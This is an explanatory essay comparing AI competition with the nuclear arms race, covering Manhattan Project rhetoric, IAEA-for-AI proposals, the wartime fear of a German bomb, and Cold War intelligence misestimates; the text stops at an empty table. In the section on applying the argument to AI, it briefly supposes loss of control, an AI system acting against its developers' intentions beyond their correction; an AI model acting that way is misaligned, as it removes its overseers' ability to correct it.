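# The nuclear arms race as an analogy for competition in AI

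## The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons

In the nuclear arms race, the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons from the late 1940s, each largely in response to the other. Politicians, company heads and scholars now use it as a model for competition in artificial intelligence (AI), in which American and Chinese companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on ever more capable systems and their governments treat the outcome as a matter of national power. Analysts have also likened AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, judged that the nuclear comparison has become the dominant one and now appears throughout government speeches, policy debates and the press.

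### Who draws the comparison, and what for

Some people who compare AI to nuclear weapons want the United States to win the race. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) put a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that matches people at most mental work), first among its key recommendations. The Manhattan Project was the American wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. The commission, which advises Congress, asked for the executive branch to have the power to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asked for AI-related goods to receive a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's top priority mark, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders ahead of others. When Axios (2025) asked about the danger that people might lose control of such a system, Michael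 Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea, granted that there were risks along the way but said he would rather see the capability in American hands than in Chinese ones. That preference does not answer whether anyone could control the system.

In February 2025, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called for a "Manhattan Project 2", according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*. He was speaking at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the original Manhattan Project had enriched uranium. The Nashville radio station WPLN reported that Wright also said the United States must win this race as it won the first, and that the visit concerned a plan to promote nuclear power as a source of electricity for AI.

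Nine months later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which his order described as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), is much more modest than that comparison suggests. It directs the Department of Energy to build a computing platform where scientists can use government supercomputers, federal datasets and AI models to work on at least twenty research problems in fields such as biotechnology and nuclear fusion. It does not commission AGI or a weapon, and its funding depends on congressional appropriations. A commentator in the South China Morning Post wrote that Washington, which owned the Manhattan Project, would only be a tenant in the Genesis Mission.

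In *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one among about five American companies and the other between the United States and China. His longer working paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), argues for a new détente built on AI arms control. It draws on the late 1950s and early 1960s, when the superpowers came close to war and then began to negotiate limits.

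Others want an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors into nuclear facilities to check that states do not divert material to bombs. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed one, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in February 2026 that the world may need "something like an IAEA" (Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). That September, a candidate to succeed Guterres called for rules like those on nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). The phrase "IAEA for AI" covers several designs. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, considered access a key ingredient and wanted inspectors to track the supply of AI chips, know where the biggest data centres are and be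 able to enter them. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, also wanted the UN inside the laboratories, because at present it deals only with AI's downstream effects and has no technical staff where companies build and test the systems.

### The nuclear chronology

These borrowings come from different decades, and the dates matter to what each can support.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
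| 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, split the uranium nucleus (fission). |
| 1939 | Albert Einstein signs a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. War begins in Europe. |
| 1942 | The US Army takes over the American bomb effort, the Manhattan Project. |
| 1945 | Germany surrenders in May. The United States tests a bomb in New Mexico on 16 July and destroys Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. |
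| 1946 | The United States presents the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refuses it. |
| 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb, in Kazakhstan. |
| 1952–55 | The United States (1952) and the Soviet Union (1955) test full-scale hydrogen bombs. Britain joins the nuclear powers in 1952; France follows in 1960 and China in 1964. |
| 1957 | Governments found the IAEA. The Soviet Union tests an intercontinental missile and launches the Sputnik satellite. |
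| 1962 | The Cuban missile crisis brings the superpowers to the edge of nuclear war. |
| 1963 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain ban all but underground tests. |
| 1967 | The American stockpile peaks at about 31,000 warheads. |
| 1968 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opens for signature. It takes effect in 1970. |
| 1972 | The superpowers cap their long-range missile launchers and restrict missile defences. |
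| 1986 | The Soviet stockpile peaks at about 40,000 warheads, and the world total at about 70,000. |
| 1987–91 | Two treaties abolish the superpowers' ground-based intermediate-range missiles and cut their long-range forces. |
| 2026 | New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, expires in February. Nine states hold about 12,000 warheads, most of them Russian or American. |

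The number of nuclear weapons has fallen a long way, but the build-up has not ended for good. Kimball (2026) wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals, in part by deploying more long-range weapons.

### Two races under one name

The phrase "nuclear arms race" covers two different kinds of contest. From 1939 to 1945 American and British scientists raced to build the first bomb, against a German programme whose progress they could only guess at. A race of this kind ends when someone tests a bomb, and the main question for a government is whether it could safely come second. After 1949 both superpowers had the bomb, and they began an arms race in the strict sense, a build-up of numbers. The United States had about 300 warheads in 1950 and a hundred times as many by 1967. No test could end that contest, and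 planners had to decide how many weapons were enough and how to protect them from a surprise attack. The two kinds of contest overlapped for a few years in the early 1950s, when the superpowers also raced to be first to build a hydrogen bomb.

People who invoke the Manhattan Project are referring to the wartime race to build the first atomic bomb, while Ferguson's détente comes from the later arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. The IAEA developed to monitor countries other than the two superpowers. Both already had hydrogen bombs when it was founded in 1957, so it is not an example of an agency that stopped the leaders from getting a weapon.

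Confusing the Manhattan Project with the later arms race can place a danger in the wrong decade, as the economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) argued in the Financial Times article *AI Is Not the New “Manhattan Project”*. He wrote that the first atomic bombs could destroy a city but not a civilisation, and that the kind of risk to all humanity that Silicon Valley now discusses arose only with the hydrogen bomb. He also cited a Brookings Institution estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Most of that went on the long build-up, which people overlook when they remember only Los Alamos.

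Which contest AI competition resembles is unclear. The commission's phrase "racing to" AGI implies a finish line. In an interview published by Homeland Security News Wire as *Who'll Win AI Race?*, the economist Jason Furman said there is no finish line and that he expected the competitors to keep racing.

### Terms from strategy and from AI

Writers on AI now use the vocabulary of nuclear strategy, sometimes loosely. Two of its terms are easy to confuse. A *pre-emptive attack* is a strike by a state that believes the other side is about to strike. Israel gave that reason for destroying Egypt's air force on the ground in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai. A *preventive attack* is a strike by a state that fears the other side will be stronger later and thinks it better to fight now. Israel's bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, since Iraq had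 no bomb and no attack under way. A raid on a rival's data centre to stop the rival from training a powerful AI system would nearly always be preventive, even if the attacker called it pre-emptive.

*Deterrence* means keeping a rival from acting by threatening harm that would outweigh the gain. An American president who promises to destroy Soviet cities if the Soviet Union invades West Germany is practising deterrence, but it works only if Moscow believes the threat. In Ferguson's account, Henry Kissinger saw in 1957 that a threat to start an all-out nuclear war lacked credibility because it put so much at risk. The strategist Bernard Brodie had argued in 1946 that armed forces had existed to win wars, but that "from now on" their "chief purpose must be to avert them", as quoted in an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposal to apply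 deterrence to AI, would have states threaten to sabotage one another's bids for superintelligence.

In a *security dilemma*, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response. Suppose a government builds missile defences purely to protect its cities. Its rival sees that fewer of its own missiles would now get through, concludes that its threat to retaliate is weaker, and orders more missiles. Both states end up with larger arsenals, though neither meant to attack.

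*AGI* is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people. A single system could draft contracts, repair software and keep accounts about as well as the professionals who do so now. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Altman's example, as Outlook India reported it, was a system that would run a major company better than any executive or do better research than any scientist. Usage of these terms also varies. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which called for a race to AGI, defined it as systems that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". That definition is much closer to superintelligence, so the commission was asking for more than a race to human-level AI.

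### What scholars have taken from the nuclear case

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two large scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, reports and policy briefs, then checked their reference lists for more. Hatz included only works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, and excluded those that engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations for AI, or only proposed extending existing treaties to particular uses of AI.

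The 43 fall into four problem areas. The first is the early years, especially 1938 to 1945, when physicists knew that a bomb was possible and some tried to delay or control it. The second is rivalry between states, which covers deterrence, races, and keeping dangerous technology from spreading. Hatz found that scholars in this area tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, but accept it for military AI. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) makes a similar objection on economic grounds, arguing that the label turns a source of growth into a contest one side must lose. The third area is international institutions and treaties, where the IAEA is often used as a model and just as often criticized. The fourth is domestic safety rules. Scholars in this area look to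 the regulation of nuclear power plants, where an operator must show in advance that risks stay below a set level, and Hatz found them quite optimistic that AI rules can build on such proven frameworks.

Critics of nuclear-inspired proposals usually point to the differences between the technologies: AI is software, private companies lead its development, it changes fast, and people disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful for more than finding an institution or policy to copy. First, it provides concepts, such as deterrence theory, that help analysts describe exactly how AI rivalry differs. Second, it provides warnings. The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and a plan for AI that froze one country's lead could be received the same way. Third, it makes bold options respectable.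 Between 1944 and 1951, serious people proposed handing all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body, so a similar monopoly over the most powerful computing hardware is at least open to discussion.

Hatz's selection criteria somewhat favour this conclusion. They would have excluded an essay that argued only that the comparison misleads and made no recommendation, so the sample leans towards authors who had already found the comparison useful. The review is therefore better evidence of how scholars use nuclear history than of how useful it is to them.

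### Testing one argument at a time

Hatz also goes a little far in claiming that these uses need no close similarity. That seems right for concepts and bold options, but a warning does need it. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a warning about AI only if today's rivals would object for the reasons Moscow did, and that has to be shown.

Klyman and Piliero charted ten similarities and ten differences between nuclear weapons and AI, and concluded that the differences matter more. They may be right, but counting similarities and differences cannot establish this, because the same difference can undermine one argument and be irrelevant to another. The fact that private companies lead in AI, for example, matters a great deal to whether two governments can agree to stop, but hardly at all to whether a missile would wreck a data centre.

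A better test of the analogy is to take one piece of nuclear reasoning, identify the conditions under which it holds, and ask whether competing AI companies and states meet them. One example is the assumption that a government will know when its rival has built the technology. This holds if success leaves evidence that outsiders can collect, and if officials believe that evidence. In 1949, American and British weather aircraft carrying paper filters collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet test, but the Modern War Institute essay recounts that some senior officials in Washington refused to believe it until they saw further intelligence. The first superintelligent system is unlikely to leave comparable physical evidence, and its own makers may take time to recognise what they have. The first condition therefore probably fails for AI, and the second was not reliably met even for the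 bomb, so a government that plans to wait for proof of a rival's breakthrough cannot rely on the 1949 precedent.

Some arguments based on the nuclear comparison apply to building AI but not to its later spread. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and training an advanced AI model needs large numbers of specialised chips. In both cases a few states control a scarce physical input, which gives them influence over who can build the technology. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, anyone can download a copy, which is impossible with a warhead. Running the copy takes far fewer chips than training the original did.

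When a condition fails, the nuclear analogy no longer supports the conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true for some other reason. Even when the condition holds, the analogy gives weaker support than it seems to. Some authors Hatz reviewed warn that nuclear history is a sample of one. Either sound strategy or luck could explain why the superpowers got through the Cold War without a nuclear exchange.

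## Building first for fear that Germany would

The scientists who first pressed the British and American governments to take the atomic bomb seriously were mostly refugees from Hitler. They had studied or worked with physicists who stayed in Germany, thought highly of them, and reasoned that if a bomb was possible, Germany might soon have one. Founders of AI companies have given much the same reason for building systems they consider dangerous. In the wartime case, historians have papers from both sides, so they can compare what the Allies feared with what Germany was doing.

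### From secrecy to a counter-threat

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in London, conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A neutron hits an atom, which releases two or more neutrons that hit other atoms, so the energy released multiplies very fast. Szilard kept the idea quiet for years. When news of fission spread in early 1939, he asked colleagues in New York and Paris not to publish measurements suggesting that uranium could sustain such a reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. Several German physicists then wrote to their own authorities about the military possibilities. On 1 September, the day Germany invaded Poland, the German Army Ordnance Office took over the research, and its "Uranium Club" of scientists first met on 16 September, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*.

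American physicists stopped publishing on fission in 1940, but only after a June paper from one laboratory, at Berkeley, had pointed to a route to a bomb. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) explain in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that anyone who knew the theory could infer from the paper that a reactor would produce a new element, later named plutonium, that could be used in a bomb. Stopping publication also gave information away. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that fission papers had vanished from Western journals and warned Stalin that the Americans must be working on a weapon.

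By the summer of 1939 Szilard had turned from promoting secrecy to approaching governments, and he drafted a letter for the more famous Einstein to sign. *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (1939) gave two pieces of evidence about Germany. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German diplomat worked at a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American uranium experiments. Both facts were consistent with either a bomb project or ordinary scientific interest. Einstein's requests were proportionate to this evidence. He asked for an official to keep in touch with the physicists, a secure supply of ore and some money for laboratories, but not for a bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee that October because, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), he believed the United States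 could not risk Hitler alone having such weapons.

In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, made the full argument for building a bomb. They calculated that about a pound of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily, would explode with the force of 1,000 tons of dynamite. In the non-technical part of *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) argued that Britain should start at once. They had no information that Germany was developing the weapon, but it could be, since the theory was already in print. They believed that no shelter would protect a population, so the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of a similar one. Separating the uranium would take at least several months, so a government that waited until Germany had a bomb would be too late.

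This is an argument for deterrence, written five years before anyone had a bomb. Frisch and Peierls thought the weapon might be unsuitable for Britain to use because drifting radioactivity would kill so many civilians, but they wanted production to start even if nobody intended to attack with it. They also listed what a government could look for: activity at the uranium mines under German control, German purchases of ore abroad, and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented what they thought was the best separation method.

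The two physicists made two large errors, which affect the case for starting early in opposite ways. They underestimated how long it would take to build the bomb. It took more than five years, which strengthens the case. But they also believed that a separation plant could be too small to attract attention. The American plants at Oak Ridge eventually consumed close to 1% of all the electricity generated in the United States. An enemy project on that scale would have been slow, expensive and hard to hide, so the Allies had a better chance of discovering it than the physicists supposed.

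### The decision to build

The MAUD Committee (1941), the British scientists who followed up the memorandum, reported that they had begun with "more skepticism than belief" and now thought a bomb could be built by the end of 1943. They estimated that a plant able to supply three bombs a month would cost £5 million, or about $20 million, but Oak Ridge cost $1.2 billion. Such an underestimate makes a rival's bomb seem more likely as well as one's own, since Germany could easily have found £5 million.

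The MAUD Committee had little evidence about Germany. It knew that Germany had gone to great trouble to obtain heavy water, a substance useful in some reactors, but it had concluded that heavy water was unlikely to be of immediate war value. Beyond that, it assumed that its own line of work would occur to "any capable physicist". The committee also gave a reason for building the bomb that did not depend on Germany. It argued that the effort would not be wasted even if the war ended first, because no nation would want to be caught without such a decisive weapon.

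American advisers reasoned in the same way. In May 1941 a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton recommended six months of intensified work. Compton wrote in *Report of the Uranium Committee* that the United States must not risk letting an enemy be first to put fission to military use, and should gain the lead in a struggle that might last a decade or more. The committee planned to reconsider the programme in about November 1941 based on the experimental results, but it planned no review of whether Germany was racing.

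President Roosevelt then committed the country in stages. On 9 October 1941 he told Vannevar Bush, his chief science adviser, to find out whether a bomb could be built and at what cost, but not to start production without his permission. In January 1942, with the United States now at war, he returned Bush's report with a handwritten "OK", as the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* recounts. In December he approved full-scale plants, which were expected to cost $500 million and eventually cost more than $2 billion. The department's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb* concludes that no single decision created the project and that the last approval was "almost inevitable" after the earlier ones.

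Between those approvals, on 9 March 1942, Bush told Roosevelt in *Bush-FDR Letter* (Bush, 1942) that the country might be in a race, but that he had "no indication of the status of the enemy program" and had taken no definite steps to find out. That June, Compton, who had seen no intelligence on Germany, warned Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping bombs in 1943. The Americans treated their own progress as evidence of Germany's, so they became surer that Germany was building a bomb as they grew more confident that they could build one themselves.

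### What Germany was doing

The early fear had a basis. Fission was a German discovery, the army had taken charge of the research, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History notes that many scientists thought Germany might be as much as two years ahead. *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (Reed, 2025), a review of a history of the German effort, describes the months from autumn 1941 to mid-1942 as pivotal for both programmes. The Allies expanded their work because a bomb might decide a long war, while Germany downgraded its own because its officials concluded that a bomb would be too hard to make before the war ended.

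In December 1941, with the Russian campaign going badly, the German authorities ordered a halt to research that would not produce results in time for use in the war. The army then decided to hand the uranium project back to a civilian research council. In June 1942 Albert Speer, the munitions minister, became convinced that pursuing an atomic bomb was futile and backed the V-2 rocket instead. The physicists had also failed to assure him that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. The rocket cost about 2 billion marks, about 200 times the roughly 10 million that Popp and colleagues estimate for the entire wartime nuclear programme.

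Popp and colleagues also asked whether Germany could have succeeded if it had tried, judging by the Manhattan Project's actual costs, labour and timetable. A uranium bomb was out of reach, because the separation plants needed too much money, power and labour and would have been easy targets for bombers. A few plutonium bombs by 1944 were just conceivable, but only if Germany had launched a large, well-organised project by about mid-1940, which it did not do. German industry produced less uranium metal in the whole war than the experimental American reactor at Oak Ridge needed for a single loading. Nobody in Germany wrote an equivalent of the Frisch-Peierls memorandum, so officials never had a sound estimate to base a decision on.

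Historians still dispute how hard the German scientists tried. Mark Walker, whose book Reed was reviewing, thinks they did what they could with the resources they had, while Popp and colleagues reply that the scientists never seriously worked on a bomb. The dispute hardly matters for the Allied decision, since on either account Germany had no production programme after 1942 and there was no race.

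Some on the Allied side nearly knew during the war that Germany was not close to building a bomb. Peierls read German physics journals in the first years of the war and found that leading physicists were still publishing on all sorts of subjects, which they would hardly have had time for in a crash programme. He called his findings reassuring. By the end of 1943 British intelligence, which had a well-placed informant in German scientific publishing, had concluded that the German work was making no real progress.

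General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, would not rely on that. In January 1944 he agreed that a German bomb was unlikely but wrote that he could not accept the conclusion as final until someone had explained away the remaining possibilities, such as repeated reports that Germany had enough raw material. He had some reason for caution. Spies can miss evidence, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, warned in March 1944 that one reassuring German paper might be meant to deceive. But no investigation can explain away every possibility, so only Germany's defeat could have met Groves's standard.

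The best evidence came from Alsos, an American intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe. At Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found papers that included correspondence with Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist. He concluded, correctly, that Germany had no bomb and would not have one in any reasonable time. That was the fact that mattered for policy, though Walker argues in the chapter *Oversimplifications* (2024) that Goudsmit misread the reasons for it, convincing himself that the Germans had not understood how a bomb would work.

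### Why the work went on

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, had joined so that the Allies could deter a German bomb. Late in 1944 he heard that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. "The whole purpose of my being in ...", he wrote in *Rotblat Account*, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He had been uneasy for months, partly because Groves had remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was also uneasy because he had inferred, as Compton had not, that Germany could not be close if the Americans were taking this long with all their resources.

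Rotblat may not have left solely out of conscience. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports the argument of Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown that he was partly pushed out. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish nationality, and a row over French scientists gave the British a reason to remove foreigners from their team. Security officers insisted that he keep his reasons for leaving to himself, so colleagues who might have agreed with him never heard them.

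Rotblat later explained why others stayed. Most often they told him they were curious whether the theory would work. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. The majority, in his view, were content to let others decide how to use their work. Fear of a Japanese bomb was not among the reasons. CERN Courier notes that it was common knowledge at Los Alamos that Japan lacked the resources to make one.

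Makhijani traces the first known discussion of targets to a meeting of the Manhattan Project's Military Policy Committee on 5 May 1943. Its members favoured a Japanese fleet at anchor, partly because the Japanese would be less able than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. Fear of German physics had thus become a reason not to use the bomb on Germany. The change of target was gradual. Groves recalled Roosevelt asking as late as December 1944 whether a bomb could be ready for use against Germany. By 23 April 1945 the stated purpose had changed completely. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves (1945) did not mention a German bomb when he stated the project's purpose, and wrote that the weapon should win the present war more quickly and that the United States would be much safer if it kept its lead.

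The project's size and cost added to the pressure to continue. The workforce had peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944, and Popp and colleagues judge that by then the project had so much momentum that stopping was out of the question. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed the war economy, warned Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion and that failure would lead to relentless investigation.

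Organised dissent came only after Germany had surrendered. In June 1945 seven Chicago scientists under James Franck, a Nobel laureate, argued that the United States should first demonstrate the bomb on a desert or barren island before observers from other countries. They thought a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control and start an arms race. They predicted that other countries might overcome the American head start in three or four years, and the Soviet Union did so in four. They also answered the argument that Congress would want a return on its money by saying that the public could understand a country making a weapon ready only for an extreme emergency. A panel of four senior physicists, including Compton and Oppenheimer, replied that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

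In July Szilard gathered 70 signatures on a petition to President Truman. The signers said they had once had to fear a German atomic attack, against which the only defense might have been a counterattack in kind, but that this danger had passed. They asked Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published the surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. The petition went through army channels and never reached him. The scientists had the most influence in 1939 and 1940, when governments could not begin without them. By 1945 the army had its plants and its bombs were almost ready, so it had little need of the scientists' consent.

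### Starting and continuing as separate decisions

A simple calculation shows why the German threat could justify starting the project but not continuing it. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody at the time wrote any down. Let the harm if Hitler alone had atomic bombs be 100, and suppose that an Allied bomb would avert only half of it, because deterrence might fail against him. Suppose also that the whole Allied project would cost 5 on the same scale. On these grounds alone, building is worthwhile if 50 times the chance of a German bomb is greater than the remaining cost.

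| | 1941 | End of 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a German bomb during the war | 20% | 0.1% |
| Harm an Allied bomb would avert if Germany had one | 50 | 50 |
| Expected harm averted | 10 | 0.05 |
| Cost still to come | 5 | 2 |

In 1941 the expected benefit was twice the cost, and any chance of a German bomb above 10% would have justified the project. By the end of 1944 much of the money had been spent, so finishing would cost less and the required chance fell to 4%. But the chance of a German bomb had fallen much further than the cost. To justify continuing on the German threat alone, Groves would have had to value the harm from a German bomb at forty times the figure used in 1941. The project might still have been worth finishing to end the war with Japan, but that was a new argument and needed its own decision. There is no official record of Roosevelt or Truman stopping to make that decision.

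The same figures give a rough estimate of what Bush lost by not seeking intelligence on Germany's progress. If he could have learned for certain in 1941 whether Germany would get a bomb, he would have had a four-in-five chance of saving the whole cost of 5, so the knowledge would have been worth 4. Real intelligence is never certain, and the answer depended partly on decisions Germany had not yet made. Even so, a modest intelligence effort in 1942 would have cost a tiny fraction of what the project did, and Germany made the deciding choice that year, before Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants.

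### Whether the sprint was a mistake

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, argues that the American rush to build the bomb was based on a mistake. Germany decided against a full programme in 1942, so the American one deterred nobody, and its main effect was to bring about nuclear weapons sooner, perhaps by a decade. At its peak the project took 0.4% of American national income in a year, which Congress would have found hard to justify in peacetime. Belfield adds that the Soviet Union caught up within four years only because its spies had access to the American work. If the bomb had arrived in the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death, the superpowers might have had a better chance of agreeing to control it. Belfield sees the same pattern in the "missile gap", a later American scare over Soviet missiles that did not exist, and fears a repeat with AGI.

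In *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997), the annotator records that Einstein later called the first letter "the greatest mistake" of his life. He also told the chemist Linus Pauling that the danger of the Germans making the bomb had been some justification for it.

That qualification is the main reply to Belfield. The people who decided in 1941 did not have the German files, and a decision has to be judged on what its makers could have known. Germany had just conquered most of Europe and had some of the best physicists in the world. If the Allies had held back and Germany had built the bomb, Hitler would have had a monopoly on atomic weapons and the Allies would have had no time to catch up. Belfield accepts part of this, granting that the scientists were arguably right to join given what they knew.

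The estimate of a decade is also doubtful. The physics was public, the British had shown that a bomb was feasible, and the MAUD Committee's second argument, that no nation would want to be without one, would have applied equally to the United States and the Soviet Union in 1946. A delay of a few years seems as plausible as one of ten. A later bomb might not have been safer either, since two hostile blocs might have acquired it without the example of Hiroshima.

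Still, Belfield points out that the wartime advisers counted pounds, dollars and scarce physicists but left out the harm of developing nuclear weapons sooner. If the illustrative calculation includes that harm by raising the cost from 5 to 15, the chance of a German bomb needed to justify starting rises from 10% to 30%, and a 20% chance is no longer enough. That result can be reversed by assuming that a Nazi monopoly would have been several times worse than the figure of 100. The disagreement is therefore largely about how bad an early nuclear age was compared with a Nazi one, which intelligence about Germany could not have settled. On balance, the decision to start looks defensible, but the failure to check on Germany before committing to full production looks much less so. By the end of 1944, the original case for building the bomb no longer held.

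### Conditions for using the argument about AI

Frisch and Peierls compared having a programme with having none. The United States already has leading AI companies, so its choice is between going as fast as possible and going somewhat slower. The benefit of going faster is only the extra protection it provides, which may be much smaller than the total harm from a rival's success. Their argument also depends on one side's bomb offsetting the other's. An American AI system might offset a hostile Chinese one, but a second hurried project adds to the danger if the concern is loss of control, in which a system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot correct it.

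Where those two conditions hold, a government still needs evidence about its rival that comes from the rival itself. An American laboratory that finds AGI easier than expected has learned very little about what Beijing has decided to fund. The mines, ore purchases and key people on Frisch and Peierls' list have close counterparts in data centres, chip purchases and the movements of leading researchers. Belfield suggests watching for researchers who suddenly stop publishing, which is how Flerov detected the Manhattan Project.

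Someone must also review the evidence on a set date, before the largest commitments are made. Compton's committee was right to schedule a review after six months, but it picked the wrong subject. Reviewers of an AI sprint would have to ask whether the rival is still sprinting, and they should not depend on the project for their budgets or careers.

Finally, a project needs a stopping rule, written while stopping is still easy. The rule would state what finding about the rival ends the sprint, and require anyone who wants to continue for another reason to argue for it openly. Groves's standard, that every possibility must first be explained away, would let a project run until its rival collapsed. The multiyear contracts that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed would give companies, their workers and their backers in Congress a stake in continuing, so the stopping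 rule would have to be in the contracts from the start.

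## Judging how far the rival has got

In 1942 Vannevar Bush could give Roosevelt no estimate of how far the German nuclear programme had got. By the 1950s, American presidents received regular forecasts of Soviet strength, which the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), founded in 1947, compiled from the views of the armed services and the State Department. The Pentagon used these forecasts to plan its forces. Some of the most important forecasts were badly wrong, at first too low and later far too high.

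### An early bomb and two false gaps

On 20 September 1949 the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet atomic bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union had already tested one on 29 August. American officials had underestimated how much priority Stalin gave the project and how much spies at Los Alamos had helped it. Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, had also thought the Soviet Union was short of good uranium ore. The mistake gave analysts good reason to avoid underestimating Soviet progress again. Five months after the test, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead.

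The next scare was about bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, Western observers counted 28 of the new Bison bombers, probably because the same few aircraft flew past more than once. Between 1954 and 1957, American analysts forecast that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range bombers. It had about 30 Bisons in 1956 and built 93 in all, none of which could fly to the continental United States and back. The United States built more than 2,500 medium and heavy jet bombers, although the earliest orders came before the scare.

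Fear of a "missile gap" followed. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik. In November the Gaither committee, a panel of outside experts advising President Eisenhower, warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers at their bases. The United States relied on those bombers to retaliate, so a few hundred missiles arriving without warning might have disarmed it. Daniel Ellsberg was then an analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. He recalled forecasts from 1958 of several hundred Soviet ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged such fears by boasting that his factories were making missiles "like sausages".

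Khrushchev was bluffing about the size of the Soviet missile force. The first Soviet ICBM was enormous and slow to fuel, and in 1958 the leadership decided against building it in quantity. American analysts had worked out how many missiles Soviet factories could produce and assumed that Moscow would build that many. In June 1961 the official estimate was still 50 to 100 Soviet launchers. By September, analysts had cut it to between 10 and 25, after Corona, the first American photographic spy satellite, had photographed more of the country. Ellsberg remembered the true count as four missiles, all at one site, when the United States had about forty.

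American missile orders went up anyway. Eisenhower's last plans were for roughly 500 silo-based Minuteman missiles and 19 submarines carrying Polaris missiles. John F. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, took office in January 1961. In February his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap. In March Kennedy nevertheless asked Congress for ten more submarines and twice the capacity to build Minutemen, and he did not scale back the buildup after the September estimate. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minutemen and 41 submarines with 656 missiles. In a speech that year, McNamara said the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

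The Soviet build-up came several years late. In October 1961 McNamara's deputy announced that the United States was well ahead, and Khrushchev then knew his bluff had failed. A year later he put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for the long-range ones he lacked, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974 that official American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers during the 1960s had mostly been too low. So governments do not always exaggerate a rival's strength, and each error looks more like an overcorrection of the one before.

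### What the two sides built

| Year | American warheads | Soviet or Russian warheads |
|---|---|---|
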